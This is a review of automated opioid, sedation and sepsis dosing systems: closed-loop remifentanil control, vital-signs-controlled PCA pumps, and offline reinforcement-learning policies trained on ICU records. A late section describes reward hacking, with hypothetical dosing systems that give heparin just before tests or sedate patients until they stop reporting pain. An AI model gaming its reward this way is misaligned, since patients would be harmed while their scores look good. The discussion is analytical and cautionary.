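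Reducing opioid doses is worthwhile only if patients do at least as well, and trials conflict on whether they do. *The validity and applications of the analgesia nociception index*, a narrative review, describes a trial by Upton and others of 50 people having spine surgery, in which ANI guidance lowered pain scores by 1.3 points in the first 90 minutes. It also lists a trial by Gall and others that found no reduction. Meijer and colleagues, who used the Nociception Level index in 50 patients having abdominal surgery, reported median pain scores of 3.2 out of 10 with guidance and 4.8 without. The average dose of fentanyl, another opioid, was about the same in both groups, but it varied more between patients in the guided group. Guidance may have helped by giving more of the drug to the patients who needed it, although a trial of 50 people is too small to confirm this.

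The newest review, *Decision support tools for adjusting perioperative opioid dosing* (2026), is more discouraging. It pooled trials of nociception monitors and found no significant effect on pain, opioid use or opioid side effects in the 24 hours after surgery. It also covers models that predict how much opioid a patient will need after surgery. These models explained 10% to 31% of the variation between patients, and nobody had tested one in clinical use. An automated opioid system can therefore use a signal that responds to painful stimuli, but there is only weak evidence that keeping that signal in range helps patients.

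### The rules of the Lille loop

The hospital in Lille connected the ANI to a pump in a system called ANI-REMI-LOOP. A computer reads the index, the heart rate and the systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) and controls an infusion of remifentanil. Earlier loops had mostly adjusted the opioid using the EEG or blood pressure. Hureau and colleagues consider the EEG score a poor guide because it is neither sensitive nor specific to nociception.

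ANI-REMI-LOOP is an expert system, meaning that people wrote all its rules. It doesn't use machine learning or adapt to the patient over time. The anesthetist starts the drug by hand and switches to automatic mode when surgery begins. The controller then uses the rules in this table to aim for a mean ANI between 50 and 75. Rates are in micrograms of remifentanil per kilogram of body weight per minute.

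| What the monitor shows | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Instant ANI below 50 and falling steeply | Gives a 10-second bolus, then waits 30 seconds |
| Mean ANI at or below 50 and falling | Raises the rate by 0.01 |
| Mean ANI between 50 and 62.5 and falling | Raises the rate by 0.01 |
| Mean ANI between 62.5 and 75 and not falling | Lowers the rate by 0.01 |
| Mean ANI at or above 75 and rising | Lowers the rate by 0.01 |

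"Falling" means dropping faster than a set slope over the last 30 seconds. (The paper gives the slope thresholds, −7 and −25, in radians, which cannot be right, though degrees would fit.) These rules can move the rate only between 0.1 and 1.2, and the controller waits ten seconds after each change.

The loop gives a bolus to compensate for the slow averages. For ten seconds, the bolus raises the infusion rate by twice its current value plus 0.0375 µg/kg/min. At a rate of 0.20, the increase is 0.4375, which adds 0.073 µg/kg over the ten seconds, or about 5 µg for a 70 kg patient. Patients in the automatic group received a bolus nearly 14 times as large, 1 µg/kg, at the start of anesthesia.

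The controller can change the infusion rate every ten seconds, but the mean ANI is averaged over four minutes. It could therefore make 24 changes before the mean fully reflected the first, and such delayed feedback tends to cause overshoot. Small steps limit the overshoot. Raising the rate from the minimum to the maximum takes 110 steps, or at least 18 minutes, so a briefly faulty index cannot send the infusion straight to its highest rate.

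The rules as printed also favor giving less drug. If the mean ANI settles at 70, inside the target range, the controller keeps lowering the rate until it gets close to 0.1. If the ANI settles at 40, well below the range, the controller does nothing, because it raises the rate only while the index is falling. The paper's summary describes a simpler rule that raises the rate whenever the mean ANI is below 50, and the software may work that way. But if the detailed rules are accurate, they would tend to reduce the total dose whether or not they kept the index in range.

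### How blood pressure overrides the index

Remifentanil can lower blood pressure and slow the heart, so a second set of rules takes priority over the ANI. If systolic pressure is below 80 mmHg, or the heart rate is below 45 beats per minute, the infusion stops. If the pressure is between 80 and 100 and lower than at the previous reading, the controller cuts the rate:

new rate = old rate − old rate × (previous pressure − current pressure) / (previous pressure − 80)

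This is the same as multiplying the old rate by (current pressure − 80) / (previous pressure − 80). When the patient's margin above 80 shrinks, the controller cuts the drug rate by the same fraction.

Suppose the infusion is running at 0.20 and the pressure falls from 100 to 95. The margin shrinks from 20 to 15, so the rate becomes 0.20 × 15/20 = 0.15. If the pressure then falls to 85, the margin shrinks to 5 and the rate becomes 0.15 × 5/15 = 0.05. The safety rules can lower the rate below the 0.1 minimum that applies to the ANI rules. The infusion stops at any reading below 80, regardless of the index.

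The blood-pressure rules lower the rate when the pressure falls but don't restore it when the pressure recovers. If the pressure goes from 100 to 90, back to 100 and down to 90 again, the rate falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to 0.05, unless the ANI rules raise it in between. Noisy readings would therefore push the dose down, which protects the circulation but could leave the patient with too little painkiller.

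The result also depends on when the monitor takes readings. If pressure drops from 120 to 95 between two readings, the rate is multiplied by 15/40 and falls to 0.075. If the monitor also takes a reading of 100 on the way down, the cut at 95 leaves the rate at 0.15, twice as high for the same final pressure. The trial measured blood pressure without a line in the artery, and an arm cuff takes separate readings, so such differences could be due to timing.

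Hureau and colleagues call the system transparent because an anesthetist can work all this out from the published rules, and a supervisor who understands why the rate is changing can tell when to switch to manual control.

### What the trial found

Between 2018 and 2022, Hureau and colleagues randomized 52 adults having surgery for burns, 26 to automatic remifentanil dosing and 26 to manual dosing. The anesthetists in the manual group also followed the ANI, aiming for 50 to 70, so the trial tested the effect of automation separately from the effect of having the monitor. In both groups, the anesthetist adjusted the sedative propofol by hand.

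The automatic group received a median of 0.125 µg/kg/min of remifentanil, 18% less than the manual group's 0.152 (p = 0.004). The automatic system changed the infusion rate a median of 57 times per patient, compared with 7 for the anesthetists. Pain scores over the two hours after anesthesia did not differ significantly, and the median morphine dose was 10 mg in both groups. This is not surprising, since remifentanil wears off within minutes and everyone received the same painkillers at the end of surgery.

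Hureau and colleagues chose the total dose as their main outcome because they thought clinicians would accept automation only if it used no more drug than they did. The reduction surprised them, but they concede that it is fairly small and may not matter clinically.

Some of the reduction may come from how each group started the drug, rather than from the loop. In the manual group, the pump first targeted a high concentration of remifentanil in the brain, 6 ng/ml, until the breathing tube was in, and then 3 ng/ml. The automatic group started with a single bolus of 1 µg/kg and a low fixed rate. Multiplying each group's median rate by its median duration of anesthesia gives about 12.3 µg/kg for manual dosing and 11.1 µg/kg for automatic. The calculation is crude, but the difference of about 1.2 µg/kg is close to the size of the starting bolus, so the different starting methods could explain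 much of it. Hureau and colleagues considered this problem and believed it would not bias the result. Starting both groups the same way, or counting only the drug given after the switch to automatic mode, would have settled the question.

The 57 adjustments did not make control more precise by the loop's own measure, the time the index spent in range. The mean ANI was between 50 and 70 for a median of 46% of the time in each group, and below 50 for 15%. Hureau and colleagues nevertheless take the number of adjustments as a sign that automation is superior.

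#### The figures on unstable circulation

The paper's most impressive result, as reported in the abstract, is that circulation was unstable for 4.2% of the time in the automatic group and 19.4% in the manual group (p = 0.010). Hureau and colleagues counted circulation as unstable when blood pressure or heart rate was more than 20% above the patient's baseline, when systolic pressure was below 75, or when heart rate was below 40.

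These percentages are medians among only the patients who had at least one episode of unstable circulation, 12 in the automatic group and 8 in the manual group. More than half of each group had none, so the median across all 26 patients in each group would be zero. More patients had an episode under automatic control (46% compared with 31%), though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

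Comparing only the patients with episodes also loses the benefit of randomization. If the loop caused brief episodes in people who would otherwise have had none, those episodes would lower the group's median duration and make the loop look better. The manual group also included two patients with persistent extra heartbeats or a persistently fast heart rate. If they were among the eight, their long episodes may have had little to do with remifentanil dosing.

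Still, the loop may have had a benefit. Among affected patients, the median total duration of instability was 2 minutes under automatic control and 10.5 under manual control. Multiplying by the number of patients gives very roughly 24 minutes of instability in the automatic group and 84 in the manual group. Low blood pressure occurred twice in the automatic group and four times in the manual group. An abnormally slow heart rate occurred three times, all in the manual group. These results are consistent with the loop catching problems early, but the numbers are too small to establish that it does.

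#### Who was watching

The anesthetist interrupted automatic mode in 9 of the 26 patients, once in five of them and twice in the other four, to give an extra bolus of remifentanil because the patient was reacting to surgery. The extra boluses may have been needed partly because the automatic ones were small.

An engineer was also in the room in case the software malfunctioned. It never did in the 26 operations, but that result is statistically compatible with a malfunction rate as high as 11%.

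The engineer and the anesthetists co-wrote the paper, and the engineer and one anesthetist had also filed for a patent in 2014 on a device for assessing a patient's need for medication and delivering it. In an announcement carried by Med-Tech News, MDoloris says it developed the loop in close collaboration with the hospital, and the trial's principal investigator calls it a "world first". The patients didn't know which group they were in, but the anesthetists did, and they set the doses in the manual group and decided when to interrupt the loop in the automatic one. A trial that started the drug the same way in both groups, at a hospital with no stake in the system, would be far more convincing than a larger trial in Lille.

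### Why the loop would be dangerous in awake patients

Hureau and colleagues think their results probably apply to any surgery under general anesthesia. This is uncertain, because the propofol left patients in both groups more deeply unconscious than intended for over half the time, and deep unconsciousness may change how the body reacts to surgery. Applying the results to awake patients would be a much larger mistake.

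Opioids kill mainly by slowing or stopping breathing. In the trial, every patient had a breathing tube and a ventilator set to 12 breaths a minute, which the anesthetist then adjusted to control carbon dioxide. If the loop had given ten times too much remifentanil, the ventilator would have kept going at the same rate. The paper reports no safety issues, but although the trial could detect harm to the circulation, it could not detect suppressed breathing, the most important harm on a hospital ward.

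The rules reflect the same setting and include no measure of oxygen, carbon dioxide or breathing rate. Their safety checks use blood pressure and heart rate, which can both still be acceptable when a person stops breathing.

The index itself could make slowed breathing worse. The ANI depends on the fast variation in heart rate that breathing causes. Researchers usually count variation as fast above 0.15 cycles per second, or nine breaths a minute. If an opioid slowed a patient's breathing below that rate, much of the variation would no longer count as fast, and the index could drop even though the patient was comfortable. The controller would treat the drop as nociception and give more opioid. This cannot happen on a ventilator, which keeps the breathing rate up.

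A needless opioid dose is also more dangerous on a ward than during surgery. During surgery, the patient has a ventilator and an anesthetist beside them, and remifentanil wears off in minutes. On a ward, the mistake might go unnoticed until the next round of checks. A dose on a ward is therefore justified only at a much higher probability of pain. Unlike unconscious patients, however, awake patients can report their pain, which helps with dosing.

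### The patient's button

In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), the patient presses a button and a pump gives a small dose of opioid. In *Low-dose intrathecal morphine versus intrathecal fentanyl for post-caesarean analgesia in a resource-constrained setting*, which used ordinary settings, each dose was 1 mg of morphine. Pressing the button again had no effect for the next five minutes, called the lockout, and the pump gave at most 10 mg in an hour. There was no background infusion, so a woman who didn't press the button got no morphine from the pump.

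In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), the patient is part of the feedback loop: they feel pain, press a button, wait for relief and decide whether to press again. Because the patient triggers each dose, PCA isn't a closed loop in the sense of a machine that acts without approval. It needs no nociception index, since the patient senses the pain directly.

The button is also a safety check, because too much opioid makes patients drowsy, and a patient who falls asleep stops pressing it. The programmed limits offer much less protection. A cap of 10 mg an hour would allow 240 mg in a day, whereas women in Singapore who used a similar pump after gynecological surgery took an average of 12.5 mg in the first 24 hours.

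This check can fail. A dose takes time to work, so a patient can press several times before the first dose has its full effect, then fall asleep while the drug is still building up. The lockout is meant to reduce this risk. The check is lost if a relative presses the button for a sleeping patient, and a background infusion weakens it because that part of the dose continues even when the patient is asleep. The button also cannot correct a poor choice of drug. ASRA's *IV Patient Controlled Analgesia* (2019), an overview from a US society of pain and anesthesia specialists, cites a blinded crossover trial in which morphine, pethidine and fentanyl relieved pain equally well but individual patients tolerated one better than another.

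Some products sold or studied as intelligent PCA leave this arrangement unchanged. *Artificial intelligent patient-controlled intravenous analgesia improves the outcomes of older patients with laparoscopic radical resection for colorectal cancer* compared a wireless pump system plus twice-daily follow-up visits with an ordinary pump. Both groups received the same drugs at the same settings, including a background infusion and a 10-minute lockout. No algorithm chose the doses, so any benefit would have come from better communication and follow-up.

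### Singapore's vital-signs-controlled pump

Nurses are supposed to notice when the button on a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump fails to protect a patient, but they cannot watch everyone all the time. Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, cite reports of slowed breathing in up to 5% of PCA patients and an estimate that a patient whose vital signs a nurse records every four hours is unmonitored more than 90% of the time.

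Their pump keeps the button and adds a finger sensor that measures oxygen saturation and heart rate. Software averages the readings over 15 seconds. If saturation or heart rate falls below its limit, the pump pauses and ignores the button. When the pause ends, the pump resumes with a longer lockout if the readings have recovered, and sounds an alarm if they haven't. A critically abnormal reading triggers an emergency stop, after which a nurse or doctor must review the patient and restart the pump by hand. The pump also pauses if the sensor supplies no reading for a whole 15-second period.

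The patient still starts every dose, but the pump can withhold a dose without human approval. Most sensor errors therefore lead to a missed dose of 1 mg, which leaves the patient in some pain, rather than an unwanted dose. The exception involves the lockout, which is initially seven minutes but can be shortened by the software for a patient who presses often and has normal readings. If the sensor wrongly showed normal oxygen, that patient could get morphine faster than from an ordinary pump, though she would still have to be awake enough to press. Like ANI-REMI-LOOP, the pump follows rules that people wrote.

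Sng and colleagues tested the pump on 19 women after gynecological surgery. All 19 had at least one oxygen saturation reading below 95%, and in 13 the drop lasted more than a minute. The median patient spent 1.9% of the time below 95%. Median pain scores after 24 hours were 0 out of 10 at rest and 3 on movement, and the women were satisfied with the pump.

The pump paused in 14 of the 19 women, a median of five times and in one case 21 times. In ten of them it made an emergency stop that only a clinician could lift. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that interference with the sensor could cause false alerts, and they don't report how many of the pauses were necessary. On a ward, a pump that a nurse has to restart in about half of patients adds to nurses' work, although it is meant to cover for them when they are absent.

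The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the pump prevented anything. Sng and colleagues contrast their 1.9% with an older study, in which patients' oxygen saturation was below 95% for 65% of the first night after surgery and 40% of the second, and suggest that their system may explain the difference. Differences in the patients, operations and pain treatments could explain it just as well. The women in Singapore were fairly healthy, and the study excluded anyone with sleep apnea or serious lung disease, the people most likely to stop breathing on an opioid.

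A fall in oxygen saturation is also a late warning. The extra oxygen that patients often receive after surgery can keep saturation normal for some time while breathing slows and carbon dioxide builds up. Sng and colleagues describe this masking effect and planned to add a measurement of breathing rate.

The group had earlier tried the same idea in women in labor, using remifentanil, which acts faster than morphine. Leong, Sng and colleagues (2017) reported in *A case series of vital signs‐controlled, patient‐assisted intravenous analgesia (VPIA) using remifentanil* that oxygen saturation stayed below 95% for more than a minute in 15 of 29 women, and heart rate stayed below 60 beats per minute for more than a minute in 7. The pump responded by reducing the dose or pausing. Leong and colleagues write that this averted further harm, which is plausible, but the readings might have recovered anyway.

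Remifentanil PCA in labor was already controversial. Kranke, Girard and colleagues (2013), in *Must we press on until a young mother dies?*, warned against treating it as a cheap substitute for an epidural. NHS Wales tells women in its *Guideline for remifentanil patient controlled analgesia PCA for labour* that about one in ten will need extra oxygen for a temporary drop in their oxygen level. The rate with the automated pump in Singapore was about one in two, but Leong and colleagues counted every drop below 95% that lasted over a minute, whether or not it needed treatment, so the difference doesn't show that the pump was more dangerous.

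A second trial of the morphine pump is under way in Singapore. The new version also monitors breathing rate, according to Veeva's public listing, *Vital signs integrated patient assisted intravenous opioid analgesia for post surgical pain*. Like the first trial, this one excludes people with sleep apnea and has no comparison group. DataLookout's *Vital Signs-Integrated Patient-Assisted Intravenous Opioid Analgesia for Post Surgical Pain*, which tracks changes to the official registry, shows that enrollment fell from a planned 150 patients to 40 and that the expected completion date has slipped to December 2027.

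Forty patients are too few to show that such a pump prevents dangerous breathing problems. Sng and colleagues cite a study of ordinary morphine PCA in which 1.62% of patients had an oxygen saturation below 90% for more than a minute. At that rate, a group of 40 using ordinary pumps would have a 52% chance of no such event.

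## Pain and sedation dosing learned from hospital records

The Lille loop and the Singapore pump follow rules that people wrote, including the size of each step. Dosing rules can also be learned from hospital records, which show what clinicians gave thousands of patients and what happened afterwards. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to search for a policy that would have earned a higher score. The pain, sedation and sepsis systems described here only recommend doses, and researchers have tested them only on past records. In the one experiment where learned policies controlled a drug, the patients were simulated.

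### From a patient's chart to a policy

Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine*, believed they were the first to apply the method to pain. They took 6,843 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and divided each stay into hours. For each hour, the state describes the patient with 20 numbers, including the pain score, heart rate, breathing rate and other painkillers given. The action is the morphine dose, at one of 14 levels from nothing to more than 20 mg. The reward scores how the patient is doing:

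reward = (pain term + heart-rate term + breathing term) / 3

The pain term falls from 1 for no pain to −1 for the worst possible pain. The heart rate and breathing rate terms are close to 1 in the middle of their normal ranges (60 to 100 heartbeats and 12 to 20 breaths a minute) and approach −1 outside them.

A dose that relieves pain this hour may slow the patient's breathing in the next, so the algorithm can't judge it by one hour's reward. It estimates a value for each dose in each state:

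value of a dose = reward + γ × (value of the best dose in the next hour)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. If a dose earns a reward of 0.4, the best dose in the next hour has a value of 5 and γ is 0.99, the first dose has a value of 0.4 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.35. The 5 is only an estimate at first, so the algorithm goes through the records many times, updating each hour's value from the next, until the values of earlier doses reflect the effects of later hours. In each state, the policy then recommends the dose with the highest value.

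The learned policy depends on the reward, which has a serious flaw. It doesn't penalize suppressed breathing much more than unrelieved pain. If the heart rate is normal, a patient in the worst possible pain who takes 16 breaths a minute scores 0.31, while a pain-free patient who takes only 4 breaths a minute scores 0.33, despite being in far more danger. Because the breathing term can't go below −1, the score would hardly change if breathing stopped altogether. The algorithm adds up rewards over the whole stay, so the learned policy may be safer than the hourly score suggests.

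Lopez-Martinez and colleagues could not measure how patients would have fared under the policy, so they compared its recommendations with what physicians did. Physicians gave morphine in 5.8% of hours, and the policy also recommended it in 99% of those. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a policy that recommended morphine every hour would reach 100%, and the learned policy did recommend morphine more continuously than physicians gave it. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues cite research in which continuous dosing relieved pain at least as well as separate doses. But their data included only separate injections, which made up 59% of morphine administrations, so an hour on a continuous infusion could count as an hour without morphine. They fairly describe the work as an "illustrative example".

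### Why rarely used doses look too good

An algorithm that learns only from hospital records can overestimate how well a dose works, and it cannot correct the error by trying the dose and observing the result. The records contain plenty of evidence about common doses, but when clinicians almost never gave a dose to a certain kind of patient, the neural network's estimate is largely extrapolation.

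Picking the dose with the highest estimated value makes this worse, because it favors doses whose values are overestimated. Suppose all 14 morphine levels are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 14 estimates will on average be 1.7 too high. The calculation for the previous hour then uses this overestimate, so the error spreads backward through the stay.

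In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records therefore contained too few untreated cases to correct a high estimate of how well such patients would do without treatment.

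Limiting the actions available to a policy can also distort its decisions. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it ventilated them noticeably more often than clinicians did. The policy had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could give. The excess disappeared once the policy could also give fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A pain policy that can only give drugs could have the same problem with patients who need something else, such as a change of position.

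In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) use two common remedies. The first is to train two networks to estimate values and calculate each update from the lower estimate. If the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9 for a common dose but 8 and 3 for a rare one, the updates use 4.9 and 3. This works when the two estimates for an unfamiliar dose differ, but it does not help if both are too high.

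The second remedy is a penalty for straying from what clinicians did. A separate network chooses the doses, and its training maximizes

2 × (value of the chosen dose / average size of the values) − (chosen dose − clinician's dose)²

Suppose doses run from 0 to 1, the clinician gave 0.2, and the first part rises steadily by a total of 0.1 between 0.2 and 0.8. The best compromise is about 0.28, so the policy stays close to the clinician's dose. If an error in the value estimates made the first part rise by 1.2 instead, the gain would outweigh the penalty up to 0.8 and beyond. The penalty therefore limits the effect of small errors but can fail when errors are large.

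It also pulls the policy toward the average dose clinicians gave. If half of them gave similar patients nothing and the other half gave 10 mg, it pulls the policy toward 5 mg, a dose none of them chose.

### One policy for pain, another for pain and survival

Romero-Hernández and Camara asked what happens when a sedation policy optimizes only for pain relief. Earlier studies of sedation and pain used rewards based on short-term measures such as pain scores, blood pressure or heart rate, and none included survival. The largest, the morphine study, covered 6,843 admissions.

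The new study used 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults, from a newer version of the same database. Each hour, the policies recommended doses of opioids and three types of sedative: propofol, dexmedetomidine and benzodiazepines (which include midazolam). They could choose any dose, not just one of a few fixed levels. Their inputs included vital signs, laboratory values, pain scores, and scales for consciousness, agitation and delirium. One set of readings can't show whether a patient is improving or getting worse, so another network summarized the whole history of the stay. The researchers trained this network to predict the next readings and whether the patient would die.

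The reward for each hour of a stay lasting T hours is

reward = −w_pain × (1/T) × (pain score / maximum score) − w_death × (1 in the last hour if the patient died, otherwise 0)

"Died" includes deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Dividing by T gives a whole stay at maximum pain the same total penalty whether it lasts two days or twenty. The pain-only policy has w_death = 0, while the joint policy has w_death set to ten times w_pain, so the penalty for a death is ten times that for an entire stay at maximum pain.

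Discounting reduces that ratio considerably, because the study sets γ at 0.99 per hour and applies the penalty for death only at the end of the stay. At the first hour of a five-day stay, the discounted penalty for death is about five times the total for constant maximum pain. The two are about equal for a 15-day stay, and the pain penalty is larger for longer stays. The intended priority on survival is therefore weak for early doses in the longest stays.

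The researchers trained and tuned the policies on 80% of the stays and tested them on the rest. For each test stay, they calculated how closely the clinicians' doses matched each policy's recommendations, then correlated this agreement with death and pain. Their rank correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

Greater agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (ρ = 0.119), while greater agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (ρ = −0.316). Both correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but with so many stays even a weak one would be. As a rough estimate from the squared correlations, agreement accounts for about 1% of the variation in mortality for the pain-only policy and 10% for the joint policy.

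#### Opioids for the patients with the most illnesses

On average, both policies stayed close to what clinicians gave, but they diverged for patients with many other illnesses, as measured by the Elixhauser index, a score calculated from a patient's diagnoses. As the score rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol than clinicians had given, while the joint policy recommended less opioid and more sustained propofol. Neither policy received the diagnoses as inputs, so both must have used something in the readings that correlates with them.

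For one patient in the paper, who had a score of 21, the joint policy tended to recommend lower opioid doses than either the clinician or the pain-only policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara say this fits guidelines for fragile patients. It is also what one would hope for, because a penalty for death gives the policy a reason to limit opioids when a patient is frail, which a reward that counts only pain does not.

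### Why agreement with survivors proves little

The study's explanation of how the policies diverged also suggests that both correlations could arise without either policy being better. Patients with many illnesses are more likely to die whatever dose they get. The joint policy departed from clinicians' dosing as the number of illnesses rose, so low agreement with it is partly a sign that a patient was sicker to begin with. The pain-only policy favored the dosing patterns that clinicians used for patients with many illnesses, so high agreement with that policy is a sign of a sicker patient.

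Patients may survive more often when clinicians' doses match a policy's, even if the dose has no effect on survival. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of patients with few illnesses die, 25% of patients with many illnesses die, and the choice of dose makes no difference to anyone. If a policy matches clinicians on the first group and differs on the second, mortality will be 5% where clinicians agreed with it and 25% where they did not, so the policy will appear to improve survival. A policy that does the reverse will appear to increase deaths, although neither policy would change how many patients die.

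The pain results are another reason for doubt. Agreement with either policy was associated with lower recorded pain, but the association was stronger for the joint policy, which also pursues another goal. A policy trained only to reduce pain should do at least as well on pain. The simplest explanation is that agreement partly reflects differences between patients, although training may also have worked better for one policy than the other.

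A high average agreement score doesn't rule out large differences in the dose a patient would get. The score divides the difference between the clinician's dose and the policy's recommended dose by the largest dose of that drug in the records, then averages over the four drugs. For example, if the largest opioid dose was 100 mg an hour, a policy that recommended 10 mg an hour when the clinician gave 5 would double the dose but still have 95% agreement for that drug. If the other three drugs matched exactly, the overall score would be almost 99%.

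Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that such comparisons can mislead. Researchers working on sepsis had plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to show that the policy was good. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients whose doses were close to zero have lower mortality on the plot. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also warns against reading higher mortality among patients whose treatment differed from the policy's as evidence that the policy is valid.

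A better comparison would include a random policy and a no-drug policy, and use patients who were equally ill. Romero-Hernández and Camara list confounding as a limitation and call their findings preliminary and observational. They plan to use statistical methods that estimate how a policy would have performed.

Those methods work poorly for long stays. Importance sampling, the basic version, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. If a policy allows only one dose per state, a patient counts only if the clinicians chose that dose every time. With 70% agreement at each of 13 decisions, that leaves 0.7^13, or about 1% of patients. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of 25 counted, and their stays were much shorter than usual. Under one version of the method, never treating anyone even scored as the best policy, because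 untreated patients were at lower risk from the start.

It is also uncertain how much weight survival should have in the reward. *medR* (2026) points out that robust patients may survive poor decisions and very sick ones may die despite excellent care, so survival is a noisy signal of whether a particular dose was right. In its experiments, a policy trained on mortality alone matched the treatment of survivors significantly less well than policies trained on other rewards. The paper recommends rewarding improvements in the patient's condition and using mortality to check whether the reward is a good one. The joint policy doesn't rely on mortality alone, because its reward also includes an hourly pain score, but the objection still applies to its penalty for death, which comes only once, possibly after hundreds of doses.

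No patient has received a dose from either policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara want such systems to serve only as decision support, and even that use would first need a prospective study in which clinicians make the decisions.

### What hourly records hide

Both pain studies divided hospital stays into hours, but clinicians do not work to an hourly schedule. For example, a patient might report a pain score of 8 at 10:05, receive morphine at 10:10 and report a 2 at 10:50. The average for that hour is 5, which hides both the severe pain and the relief. This matters for morphine because an injection starts to work within 5 to 10 minutes.

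In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied the problem in insulin dosing. They first searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for cases where a high or low glucose reading led someone to change the infusion. The median response time to a high reading was 14 minutes, so the reading and the response usually fell in the same block of time.

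Researchers often divide the records into blocks of time and pair the treatment in each block with readings from the block before. Suppose glucose is normal at 9:30 and high at 10:05, and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:19. With one-hour blocks, the insulin change appears to follow the normal reading and come before the high one. A policy trained on such data could learn that insulin raises glucose. Frost and colleagues found that more than 70% of the pairs were reversed in this way, and the share rose with longer blocks.

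Frost and colleagues tested the effect on dosing in a diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect policy treated virtual patients at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They kept one copy of the records with the original timing and made others with the data cut into blocks of two or four hours. They trained three algorithms on each version, then let the new policies control the insulin of six virtual patients not used in training.

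The two algorithms designed to improve on past treatment did best when trained on data with the original timing, clearly outperforming the policy that had produced the records. Training on resampled data reduced performance by up to 60%. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the treatment it had learned from.

The usual check on past records, which trains another network to predict how much reward a policy would earn, did not detect this problem. Its predictions were reasonably accurate with the original timing. With the data grouped into blocks, they were 1.5 to 3 times higher than the reward the policies achieved, because the check used the same distorted records as the training. A hospital relying on this check could have chosen a policy that made treatment worse.

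Shorter blocks solved only part of the problem. Another copy of the data divided each decision into ten-minute steps, so an infusion left unchanged for two hours became twelve decisions to keep it the same. Policies trained on this copy did better than those trained on longer blocks, but worse than those trained on the original timing. This held even when they could act every ten minutes, as a pump would. Frost and colleagues suspect that more decisions gave small errors more chances to build up and carry the patient into states that were rare in the training data.

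The damage may be smaller in practice than in the simulation. The simulation used random intervals, whereas real clinicians come back sooner when a patient gets worse, and its virtual patients are simpler than real ones. Nobody has repeated the experiment with pain, which is harder to simulate than glucose. Still, Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed on offline reinforcement learning in healthcare had resampled their data. Only three had tested a policy in people, and none of those involved a painkiller or sedative.

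### When the score improves and the patient doesn't

A policy can also earn a high reward in a way that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Challen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system that doses heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little heparin allows clots and too much causes bleeding, so hospitals monitor it with the aPTT, a blood test of how long blood takes to clot. The designers want steady control but can reward the system only for test results, so it might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. Every result would be in range, but the patient could be unprotected between tests.

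A policy rewarded for low pain scores could similarly gain by sedating patients until they stop reporting pain, since a heavily sedated patient may not report any. Neither pain study reports that its policy did this. An offline policy could learn to do it from records in which deep sedation and low pain scores occur together, even though it can't experiment.

Challen and colleagues describe another hypothetical heparin system, which keeps learning while it treats patients. It tries dangerously large doses to test whether they bring the aPTT into range faster. This is unsafe exploration, which offline learning avoids during training. In 2019 Challen and colleagues called these problems "merely theoretical in medicine".

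Even if their heparin system controlled the drug well, it might delay a patient's other medicines to keep the aPTT in range as much as possible, because the reward did not include them.

### Adding dangerous decisions to the reward

One response is to list the decisions a system should never favor and penalize them. Festor, Jia and colleagues tried this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) with the AI Clinician, which members of the same team had built. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

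Experts defined four dangerous decisions, some giving too little treatment and others too much. The table shows how often clinicians made each one when the situation arose. Blood pressure is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

| Situation | Decision counted as dangerous | How often clinicians made it |
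|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 liters of fluid retained | The highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

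Festor and colleagues retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records met one of these definitions. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy.

Clinicians made 21,489 of these decisions at 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. It did better than clinicians in three of the four situations, but in the rarest, with both pressures low, the difference could have been due to chance. The retrained version recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made. It recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that clinicians had left untreated.

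Festor and colleagues describe this as improving safety without a real loss of performance. The improvement is encouraging but small for a system trained specifically to avoid these decisions, and it was measured on the training data, not on new patients. They also did not assess whether avoiding the decisions would have improved patients' outcomes.

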